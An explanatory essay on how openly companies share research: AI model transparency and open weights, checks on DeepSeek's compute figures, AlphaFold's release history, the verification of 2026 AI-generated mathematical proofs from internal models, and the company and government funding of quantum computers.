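OpenAI and Anthropic disclose roughly what Bostrom's argument would recommend. In the 2025 index, both earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing safeguards, but none for compute. Google earned 20% for risks and 40% for safeguards, and xAI earned nothing for either. Concern about a race cannot justify Google's and xAI's low scores on risks and safeguards, since Bostrom's argument favors sharing safety work.

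Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that openness is the most important question. She worries that AI research, whether open or secret, will speed up the development of dangerous general-purpose models.

### Why Chinese companies release more

The study of unicorns found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. Leading Chinese companies also release more of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time.

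Chinese companies have several commercial reasons to release their models' weights for free. Free weights can attract developers who would otherwise pay for a better-known American model. A European bank that would never send customer data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own computers. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so they benefit when other firms supply the computers that run their models. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when people use its free models.

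Openness also helps with hiring, as it once did for OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a technical lead protected by secrecy would be temporary, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. The Chinese government also encourages open-source AI, though it is hard to tell how much this affects the companies' decisions.

Most of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took a clear lead, because it would then have more to lose by giving its best model away. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, and Mistral, a French company known for open models, kept its main 2025 model closed.

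### What open weights let outsiders check

Open weights do not make a company transparent. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points in the 2025 index, less than OpenAI or Google, even though both gave away their main models. The weights answer some questions completely and others hardly at all:

| What an outsider wants to know | Access through the company's service | Open weights | Weights, training data and code |
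|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model does on a test | Yes, while that version is available | Yes | Yes |
| The model's size and design | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it saw the test questions in training | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes |
| How much compute the final training run used | No | Only as a rough check | Yes |
| How people use it | No | No | No |

The third question matters because a model can score well on a test by memorizing the answers. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs of memorization, but they can't search the training data for test material without access to it.

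DeepSeek's V3 model is a good example of a rough check on compute. The company reported in December 2024 that the final training run took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, which anyone can confirm from the weights, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is then

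6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.79 million chip-hours, this comes to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its maximum speed at the usual precision. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The claim is plausible but not proven, because the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek and the calculation leaves out all the experiments before the final run.

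DeepSeek went further with its next major model, R1, by describing the training method in a peer-reviewed article in Nature in 2025. Other researchers could try the method on their own models, but they could not recreate R1 because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to reproduce its training data, and only IBM released code for both training and running its model. IBM estimated that the main training run cost $2 million, so a well-funded public laboratory could afford to repeat the work. Doing the same for a frontier model would be much harder.

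## Protein structures and mathematical proofs made with company models

AI companies now do basic research in fields outside computing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The companies have released most of these results for free but have been less willing to share the models that produced them.

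### AlphaFold and the public data behind it

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years.

Since 1971, biologists have deposited the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that governments largely pay for. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. A common estimate is roughly $100,000 per structure, so repeating the experiments would cost about $17 billion. A company would be very unlikely to spend that much on data for a model that might not work.

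AlphaFold 2 also used public collections of protein sequences, many of them from genome projects. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too. Pairs that change together across related species are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2's neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from known structures.

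The test of AlphaFold was also public. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score over all the proteins was 92, close to the accuracy of an experiment.

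In July 2021 DeepMind published the method in Nature and released the code and the trained parameters. It also worked with a publicly funded European institute to put its predictions online for free, with more than 200 million available by 2022. DeepMind did not release the training code, but an academic-led group called OpenFold wrote its own and trained an equivalent model. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington, whose laboratory had built a similar program.

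### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021 under Hassabis. It could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so AlphaFold 3 was much closer to a commercial product than AlphaFold 2.

This time Nature published the paper without the code. Scientists could use the model through a website, but only for non-commercial work. At first they could make only ten predictions a day, and they could not try out a new drug because they had to choose from a short list of small molecules. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, arguing that neither reviewers nor readers could test the paper's claims. Nature's editors defended the decision, partly because they wanted companies to keep publishing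 in peer-reviewed journals.

Within days DeepMind promised to release the code in six months, and it did so that November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply to Google for the trained parameters. The terms also forbade them to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

By then other groups were rebuilding the model. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024. In November researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, along with its code, parameters and training data, all free even for commercial use. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance built versions too. The Nature paper had described the method in detail and most of the training data was public, so withholding the code gave Google and Isomorphic a head start of only months.

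Isomorphic has been more secretive since. In February 2026 it described a new drug design system, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. It published the scores but not the model, the code or the method. It also keeps its drug candidates private, including those it is developing with Eli Lilly and Novartis under agreements worth up to nearly $3 billion.

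A rival trying to match the new system has no detailed paper to work from. The work became less open as it approached a product, which fits the theory of Aghion and colleagues fairly well. But a company also did the early, open stage, which a university would have done under their theory.

### The mathematics of 2026

The most striking mathematical results came from unreleased company models. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. By September 21, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million. OpenAI published a much larger batch of results in October.

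In October, Anthropic used an internal model to produce faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science. The first, called 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The best previous methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points.

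Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that they believed this largely because many people had tried and failed. Each problem also has 15 to 20 equivalents, and a faster algorithm for the problem would give faster algorithms for those too.

Anthropic's model lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first change saves about 1% of the steps, and the new method may require extra work that cancels out the saving. The result's importance is theoretical, because researchers had used the old limits to argue that many other problems were hard.

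Anthropic then sent the proof to two academic specialists. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified it, added missing citations and strengthened the result. They state on the first page that the proof was not theirs.

In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solved another old problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI has released. They found a new way to compute a network's minimum spanning tree, which is the least expensive set of links that connects every point, such as the cables needed to join a group of towns. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network, as some earlier ones did, but it does not rely on random choices. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, while they verified,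 simplified and clarified the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of the problems. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He guided the search himself, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Terence Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*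 (2026) that this was an internal version of Claude.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

A result on the invariant subspace problem followed on December 2. A rotation in ordinary space leaves its axis in place, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Anthropic's internal model found an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result as a five-page paper signed by Claude.

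| Problem | Who chose it | Model | Publication | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Anthropic | Internal | Paper by two academics | The two academics |
| Minimum spanning tree | Apparently the three authors | Released | Paper | The authors |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, at Anthropic | Internal | Lean code only | Lean users and several independent programs |
| Invariant subspaces | Anthropic | Internal | Five-page paper | Anthropic's researchers and proof-checking programs |

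### What outsiders can check

Nobody needed access to Claude to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, which volunteers finished in about a day:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
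- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one that looks like it.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

This is a stronger check than most human proofs get, and it doesn't require trusting Anthropic. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours.

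A successful Lean check does not verify a separate written argument, though. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. A reader who finds an error in the written proof therefore can't assume that the Lean proof fixes it. Many of OpenAI's October results had not been through the full set of Lean checks by mid-November. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) complains that some of the papers contain errors serious enough to require retraction.

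A verified proof can also leave mathematicians with little understanding of why a theorem is true. Tao expects it to take some time to extract the ideas from Alpöge's code, although in this case people can at least ask the author. In a series of posts in September, Tao (2026) had explained that mathematicians valued the Navier–Stokes problem mainly for the new methods they hoped to develop while solving it, since engineers can already simulate fluids well enough for most purposes. An AI solution that nobody understands could remove the reason to work on the problem without supplying those methods.

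Outsiders can't give the internal model the same problem again or try it on a related one. They also can't find out how often it fails by checking the published proofs. Suppose a company publishes 370 valid proofs. If it tried 500 problems, its model solved 74% of them, but if it tried 50,000, the model solved less than 1%.

AlphaFold 3 was harder to check than any of these proofs because a predicted structure contains no evidence that it is right. Biologists have to compare the structure with experimental results or test the model on many known structures, and the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 limited the number and kind of tests they could run. Keeping a model secret therefore hinders verification less in mathematics than in almost any other science.

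### Who chooses the problems

Only a company's employees and the people they invite can put a problem to an internal model, so the company decides which problems it is used for. A problem's fame probably counts for a lot in that choice, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much better advertising than an equally difficult result that only 30 specialists care about. Companies also influence when results are announced. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was subject to a constraint, which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

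In September 2026 nine prominent mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, formed AGMAI, an advisory group on AI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining a board of its own, but according to the group, they decided with the company's agreement to set up an independent one. The members take no payment from AI companies. Martin Hairer, a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality rules.

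AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians before making the recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies continue, it recommends that they publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also asks them to say how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

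OpenAI followed some of this advice. With its October results, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published statistics on attempted problems, estimates of the computing used and Lean versions of many proofs. But it released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, covering fewer than 3% of the 372 results Huiberts counts.

The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive public service at the time, or about 1,100 hours for all 372 results. The figure leaves out the cost of training the model and may leave out failed attempts, but it suggests that a university could afford to use such a model if OpenAI made it available, so permission may be a bigger obstacle than money for this kind of work.

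### Unequal access

Many mathematicians object to this arrangement partly because the models learned from their work. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read online, according to Scientific American, so the models could learn from these papers much as AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* adds that the models' output often doesn't cite the human work it draws on. Some academics now have to compete with these models.

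Marco Gualtieri's *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026) goes further, accusing the leading American companies of trying to privatize all scientific inquiry. Gualtieri contrasts them with Bell Labs and the Human Genome Project, though Bell Labs also belonged to a company. His charge is too broad to fit the results, because nobody can own a theorem and the companies have published these proofs for free. It is more persuasive about the tools, which the companies do own.

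The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi worries that restricted access will make such work harder to verify independently, according to EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research* (2026). One of his examples is the Riemann proof, but outsiders verified it in a day without the internal model. His concern is more convincing for his other example, an attack on a type of encryption that also involved an unreleased model. Cryptographers want to know which systems might fail next, and a published attack only shows that the system it breaks is vulnerable.

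Company mathematicians have an obvious advantage in access to AI. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that Alpöge can use Anthropic's most advanced models and tools. By contrast, Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, does not have a professional AI account. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she proposes that every mathematical paper list the resources its author had, so that readers could see whether a result came from an unusual idea or a large budget.

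The companies have mainly responded by offering academics the models they already sell. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes a program that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The program helps people like Tumpach but does not include models that OpenAI keeps internal. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model behind that month's results.

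Some academics have received results from an internal model they could not use. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got a finished proof from Anthropic, and other experts in their field resented being left out. Companies could work with academics less selectively. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, between universities, companies and governments. The category theorist Matteo Capucci (2026) reads AGMAI's advice as favoring a simpler solution, in which companies give all mathematicians equal access to their frontier models.

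### Are released models good enough?

If released models can already produce major results, access to internal ones matters less. The minimum spanning tree algorithm and the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture are both good evidence for this view. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that a system of polynomial equations can be reversed if it passes a certain simple test. Alpöge disproved it in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model already on sale, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, so an academic had a part in choosing it.

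Vassilevska Williams makes the same argument about the 3SUM proof, even though an internal model found it. She had suggested the approach to her students years earlier, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, wrote up several failed attempts. She says two simple prompts to a released version of Claude, along with Akmal's notes and two published papers, would have been enough to complete the proof.

This shows how much the proof relied on existing academic work, but it's weaker evidence that the internal model was unnecessary. The missing step was to find the right tensor, a kind of mathematical object, to use in the approach. She had already seen the solution when she prompted Claude to try one of two tensors from a 1982 paper. Without that hint, a researcher would have had to guess which of many old ideas to combine, as she and Akmal had been doing without success.

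A more direct comparison comes from First Proof, a test that mathematicians built from ten small results in their own unpublished research. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that before the first round, in early 2026, the best public models could prove only two. Unreleased company systems did much better. Both public and internal models have improved greatly since then, so the old scores don't reliably show how large the gap is now.

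The gap may be a few months for any particular level of ability. That is shorter than the time Celera controlled its genes, but the first person to prove a theorem traditionally gets most of the credit, and a company with a better model can try the famous problems first. Harvard CMSA's report recommends giving less credit for being first, especially when AI could have found the argument with little work, and more for explaining results and asking new questions. Universities could make that change without waiting for companies to release anything.

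## Quantum computers and the mix of company machines and public money

Companies build most of the leading quantum computers and most of the leading AI models. An AI company can sell each model while it works on the next, but nobody has yet built a quantum computer that is worth more than it costs to run. Quantum companies therefore depend on investors, profits from other products, and governments. The United States government pays these companies and tests their designs but does not build a machine itself, while in China public laboratories lead.

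### Physical and logical qubits

Each atom or superconducting circuit that stores information in a quantum computer is a physical qubit. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control easily disturb it, and even on good machines about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. If each operation fails with probability *p*, a program of *N* operations has a probability of about e^(−Np) of finishing without an error. At *p* = 0.1%, a program with 1,000 operations works 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 works about once in 22,000 tries. The best-known useful programs need hundreds of millions of operations.

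Engineers hope to solve this by combining many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which keeps its information even when some of the physical qubits fail. An ordinary computer can do something similar by storing three copies of a bit and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

Quantum computers can't use this method directly, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys the combination of 0 and 1 that it holds. Quantum error correction spreads the information over a group of qubits and uses extra qubits to check whether neighboring qubits still match, without reading what they hold. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, then works out which errors most likely occurred.

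The checks also go wrong sometimes, so error correction helps only if the physical qubits are good enough to begin with. For the surface code, the most widely studied method for qubits on a chip, the limit is an error rate of about 1%. Each logical qubit is a square patch with *d* × *d* qubits for the data and *d*² − 1 for the checks. A common rule of thumb is

logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d + 1)/2).

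Suppose a program can tolerate one error per billion steps. The rule then gives these sizes:

| Physical error rate | Patch width *d* | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53 | 5,617 |
| 0.2% | 23 | 1,057 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 449 |

Making physical qubits five times as reliable cuts the number needed by more than 90%. Even so, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would need almost half a million physical ones, while Google's Willow chip has 105. A university group can make a few dozen chips and keep the best one, but it takes a factory to make the thousands of chips that must all behave alike in a large machine, plus the refrigeration, wiring and electronics to run them.

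### From university physics to company machines

The physics behind Google's and IBM's chips came from a public university. In 1984 and 1985 John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a circuit in which a thin insulator separated two superconductors. The circuit obeyed quantum rules that physicists usually see only in single particles. It could escape from a state it lacked the energy to leave, and it absorbed energy only in fixed amounts. Engineers could therefore design a circuit that behaved like an atom. The US Department of Energy supported the work, and the three physicists won the Nobel Prize in 2025.

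In 1994 Peter Shor, working at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could quickly find the factors of huge numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. This gave governments a strong reason to care about quantum computers, and American military and intelligence agencies then funded many of the university groups trying to build qubits. In 1995 Christopher Monroe, David Wineland and colleagues at a federal laboratory in Colorado performed a basic quantum operation on a trapped ion, an electrically charged atom.

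Companies later hired from these groups or grew out of them. Google started a quantum laboratory in 2012, hired Martinis and much of his university team in 2014, and later made Devoret its chief scientist for quantum hardware. Monroe co-founded IonQ in 2015. In 2021, the industrial company Honeywell and a British software firm formed Quantinuum, which also uses trapped ions. IBM relied more on its own laboratories, which had long done open-ended physics research.

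This resembles what happened in AI, but Google hired Martinis long before quantum computers had a use, whereas the AlexNet team's method clearly worked by the time Google bought the team. The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's laboratory, explain the attraction in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They expect quantum computers to calculate how molecules and materials behave where ordinary computers can't, and to supply AI models with the results as training data. A company that already sells AI and computing power could use such a machine in several of its businesses, much as AT&T could use discoveries in many parts of its network.

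### The hardware in late 2026

The number of qubits is a poor guide to what a quantum computer can do. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random programs of increasing size on machines from three companies. They scored each machine by the number of operations in the largest program it could run reliably, leaving out programs that are easy for ordinary computers. They also put two useful tasks on the same scale. One is breaking RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption. The other is calculating an energy level of FeMoco, part of the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia.

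| Machine or task | Physical qubits | Operations in largest program | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 in five days | – | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco in five days | – | 340 million | 800 |

To break RSA-2048, Helios would have to run programs about 170,000 times larger than it can now, and Willow more than a million times larger. Scores have been doubling every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At that pace they would reach the target between 2050 and 2070, but Proctor and colleagues expect growth to level off before then because physical errors limit it. Companies that promise useful machines within a few years are counting on error correction for faster progress.

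So far, error correction has reduced the size of the general programs that quantum computers can run. With four logical qubits and an error-correcting code chosen for its simplicity, Helios could run only 40 operations. Proctor and colleagues don't present this as the best the machine can do, but the result shows how much of a small quantum computer is used to protect the data.

The study came from Sandia National Laboratories, which Bell Labs once ran, but many of its authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines scored best. The ranking is still believable because Quantinuum can move its ions so that any two of them interact, while qubits on Google's and IBM's chips connect only to their neighbors. Google's chip is far faster than Quantinuum's machines, however, and that will matter once both kinds of machine have enough reliable qubits.

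Individual parts of error correction now work well. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits in 20 of Helios's physical ones. A typical operation on the pair failed 0.028% of the time, compared with 0.12% for unprotected qubits. They estimate that the first useful programs will need an error rate between one in a million and one in a hundred million, so the logical qubits must become at least 280 times more reliable. In simulations, the better physical qubits already in test devices would be enough to achieve this improvement.

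These operations are among the easier ones, which are not enough on their own for a full quantum computer. The remaining operations use specially prepared "magic states", which take a lot of resources to make. *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) describes a less resource-intensive way of making them, which Google demonstrated in October 2026. The method reduced errors on Willow by a factor of about 40, according to *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique* (Kitson, 2026).

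The decoder also has to keep up with the machine. In December, Quantinuum completed a computation that used both kinds of operation while Nvidia chips decoded the errors as they occurred, according to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026).

Records for logical qubits are hard to compare. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the company's code could only detect errors, not correct them. The usual response to a detected error is to discard the run and start again, which works only for short programs. If each step has a 1% chance of a detected error, a program with 1,000 steps finishes without one about once in 23,000 attempts.

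Discarding runs can also make an error rate look better. When Berthusen and colleagues discarded the 0.4% of runs with the lowest decoder confidence, their measured error rate for storing data fell by about 80%. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low 0.0005% failure rate on Helios. Such figures are therefore comparable only if the experiments measured the same operation and treated doubtful runs in the same way.

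### How DARPA tests company designs

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033. It has assessed more than 20 organizations. DARPA listed these active participants on October 8, 2026:

| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Describes a plausible design | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
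| B, one year | Plans the research, the prototypes and how to reduce the main risks | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Works with a government team that tests whether the design is buildable and will run as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

The stages do not rank the companies. Google is in Stage A partly because it joined in September 2025, months after most of the others. Microsoft and PsiQuantum came through an earlier pilot program. Atom Computing, which had already built an array of more than 1,000 atoms, also took part in the pilot but did not reach its final phase. It later entered the main program and reached Stage C in October 2026 with Diraq, IBM and IonQ.

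Some of the companies are foreign. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) included firms from Australia, Canada and Britain, and Quandela is French. According to Executive Gov, DARPA also plans to use federal and state laboratories for the testing. In this program, public scientists examine machines that companies design and own.

The four companies that reached Stage C in October will receive about $200 million in new funding, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). The average of $50 million each is far below the $300 million maximum. DARPA had already invested more than $650 million in quantum computer companies. The Pentagon also offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of about $150 million for manufacturing.

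DARPA doesn't plan to choose a single winner, so it keeps several rivals, unlike the Air Force in Hitch's aircraft example. It can compare six Stage C companies and stop funding any of them, but a company with other money can continue.

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different designs face different obstacles. The program's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, sounded more confident in October, when he said that DARPA "increasingly" expects someone to do it, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026).

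This forecast does not require much confidence in any one company. If the six Stage C companies had independent chances of success, an 11% chance for each would give a 50% chance that at least one would succeed. With all 15 companies in the table, 4.5% each would be enough. But the chances are not fully independent, because all 15 companies need good decoders and programs valuable enough to pay for the machine, and better ordinary computers would make the cost of every company's machine harder to justify.

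Outsiders can't easily check DARPA's reasoning. The agency promises to report its findings to other parts of the US government, while the public mainly learns which companies have advanced. A fuller public account would be particularly useful in Microsoft's case, because in 2025 several physicists disputed the company's evidence that it had made the unusual type of qubit its design depends on.

### Subsidies in exchange for shares

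In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*. The money comes from a program meant to strengthen American chip manufacturing. The letters describe planned funding, not final awards.

| Company | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| IBM | $1 billion |
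| GlobalFoundries | $375 million |
| Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum, Rigetti | $100 million each |
| Diraq | up to $38 million |

About 68% of the money is for factories. IBM will add $1 billion of its own and set up a subsidiary, Anderson, to make superconducting quantum wafers, according to Manufacturing Dive. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, will start a business to make parts for several types of quantum computer. The other seven companies will work on engineering problems such as uneven chip quality, refrigeration, and light lost inside optical parts.

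A shared factory is a sensible use of public money, because several competing designs could benefit from it. The case for IBM's subsidy is weaker. IBM had already planned to build an error-corrected quantum computer by 2029, so it might have paid for more of the factory itself.

In return, the government will receive a minority stake in each company, including 1% of GlobalFoundries. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a firm can make a fortune from publicly funded research without the government owning any of the firm. A stake gives taxpayers a share of the gains, and some politicians have proposed similar stakes in AI companies. The share may be small, though. If a company's value rose by $10 billion, a 1% stake would gain $100 million.

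The stakes are non-controlling by design, and the government received no board seats when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The announcement does not require the companies to publish their research or license their patents. The 1956 decree did far more to open Bell Labs' technology to others, and it cost the government no money.

Owning shares could also compromise the government's judgment. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and PsiQuantum are in DARPA's final stage and on the Commerce Department's list. If DARPA finds a serious flaw in one of their designs, its report could reduce the value of another department's investment. The shareholdings are probably too small to influence DARPA's engineers much, but the possible conflict of interest is another reason for DARPA to publish its reasoning.

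### Public laboratories in China

Two of China's largest technology companies have left quantum computing research. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. In January 2024 Baidu announced that it would donate its laboratory to a government-run institute in Beijing. Baidu had built a 10-qubit computer and a 36-qubit chip, according to Physics World's *Baidu and Alibaba plan to quit quantum computing research* (2024).

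Neither company has explained why, according to DatacenterDynamics. Physics World suggests that the companies expected AI to become profitable sooner, or that the government wanted more control over quantum research. The commercial explanation is simpler, since Alibaba said it would concentrate on AI and its laboratory employed only about 30 people. But both companies gave their equipment to public institutions in the same winter, and the government named quantum computing a priority that January, so government pressure may have played a part.

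In the model of Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, moving research from a company back to a university is never worthwhile. If the model is right, Alibaba and Baidu started too early, when the work was still cheap and uncertain enough to suit a university. Google and IBM also started early but have continued, perhaps because they have more money, expect larger profits or receive more help from the state.

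China's leading group is at the University of Science and Technology of China, a public university in Hefei. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the group's 107-qubit chip to move logical qubits and operate on them while correcting errors. Most of the other institutions involved are also public universities or state laboratories. The main exception is QuantumCTek, a company that grew out of the university.

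The operations still fail often. The one that links two logical qubits had an average accuracy of about 64%, much worse than on Helios, although linking two separate patches on a chip is harder than working with two logical qubits in the same block of ions. The chip is about the same size as Willow, so a public laboratory can build hardware comparable to Google's if the state pays for it. It is unclear whether it can also make thousands of such chips.

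### What public laboratories contribute elsewhere

In the West, universities still work on hardware. In 2025 physicists at Caltech trapped 6,100 atoms as qubits, the largest array of its kind at the time, though they had not yet made the atoms compute together. But much academic work is now in theory and testing, which cost far less than building a large machine.

Better error-correcting codes could reduce the number of qubits a company has to build. Researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic designed codes that fit 195 logical qubits into 975 data qubits, according to *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026). That is five data qubits for each logical qubit, compared with 225 for the best surface code patch in the earlier table. In simulations, two failures occurred in 15 billion operations. Nobody has run these codes on a quantum computer, and they would need additional qubits to check for errors.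 If they work, the necessary factories could be much smaller.

Academics also use company machines. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment with 70 logical qubits. The machine took about 15 minutes to finish a calculation that would have taken leading methods on ordinary computers far too long. In earlier experiments of this type, nobody could check the answer once the problem became too hard for an ordinary computer. In this one, the researchers designed programs whose structure exposes errors, so they could estimate how accurately the machine had run.

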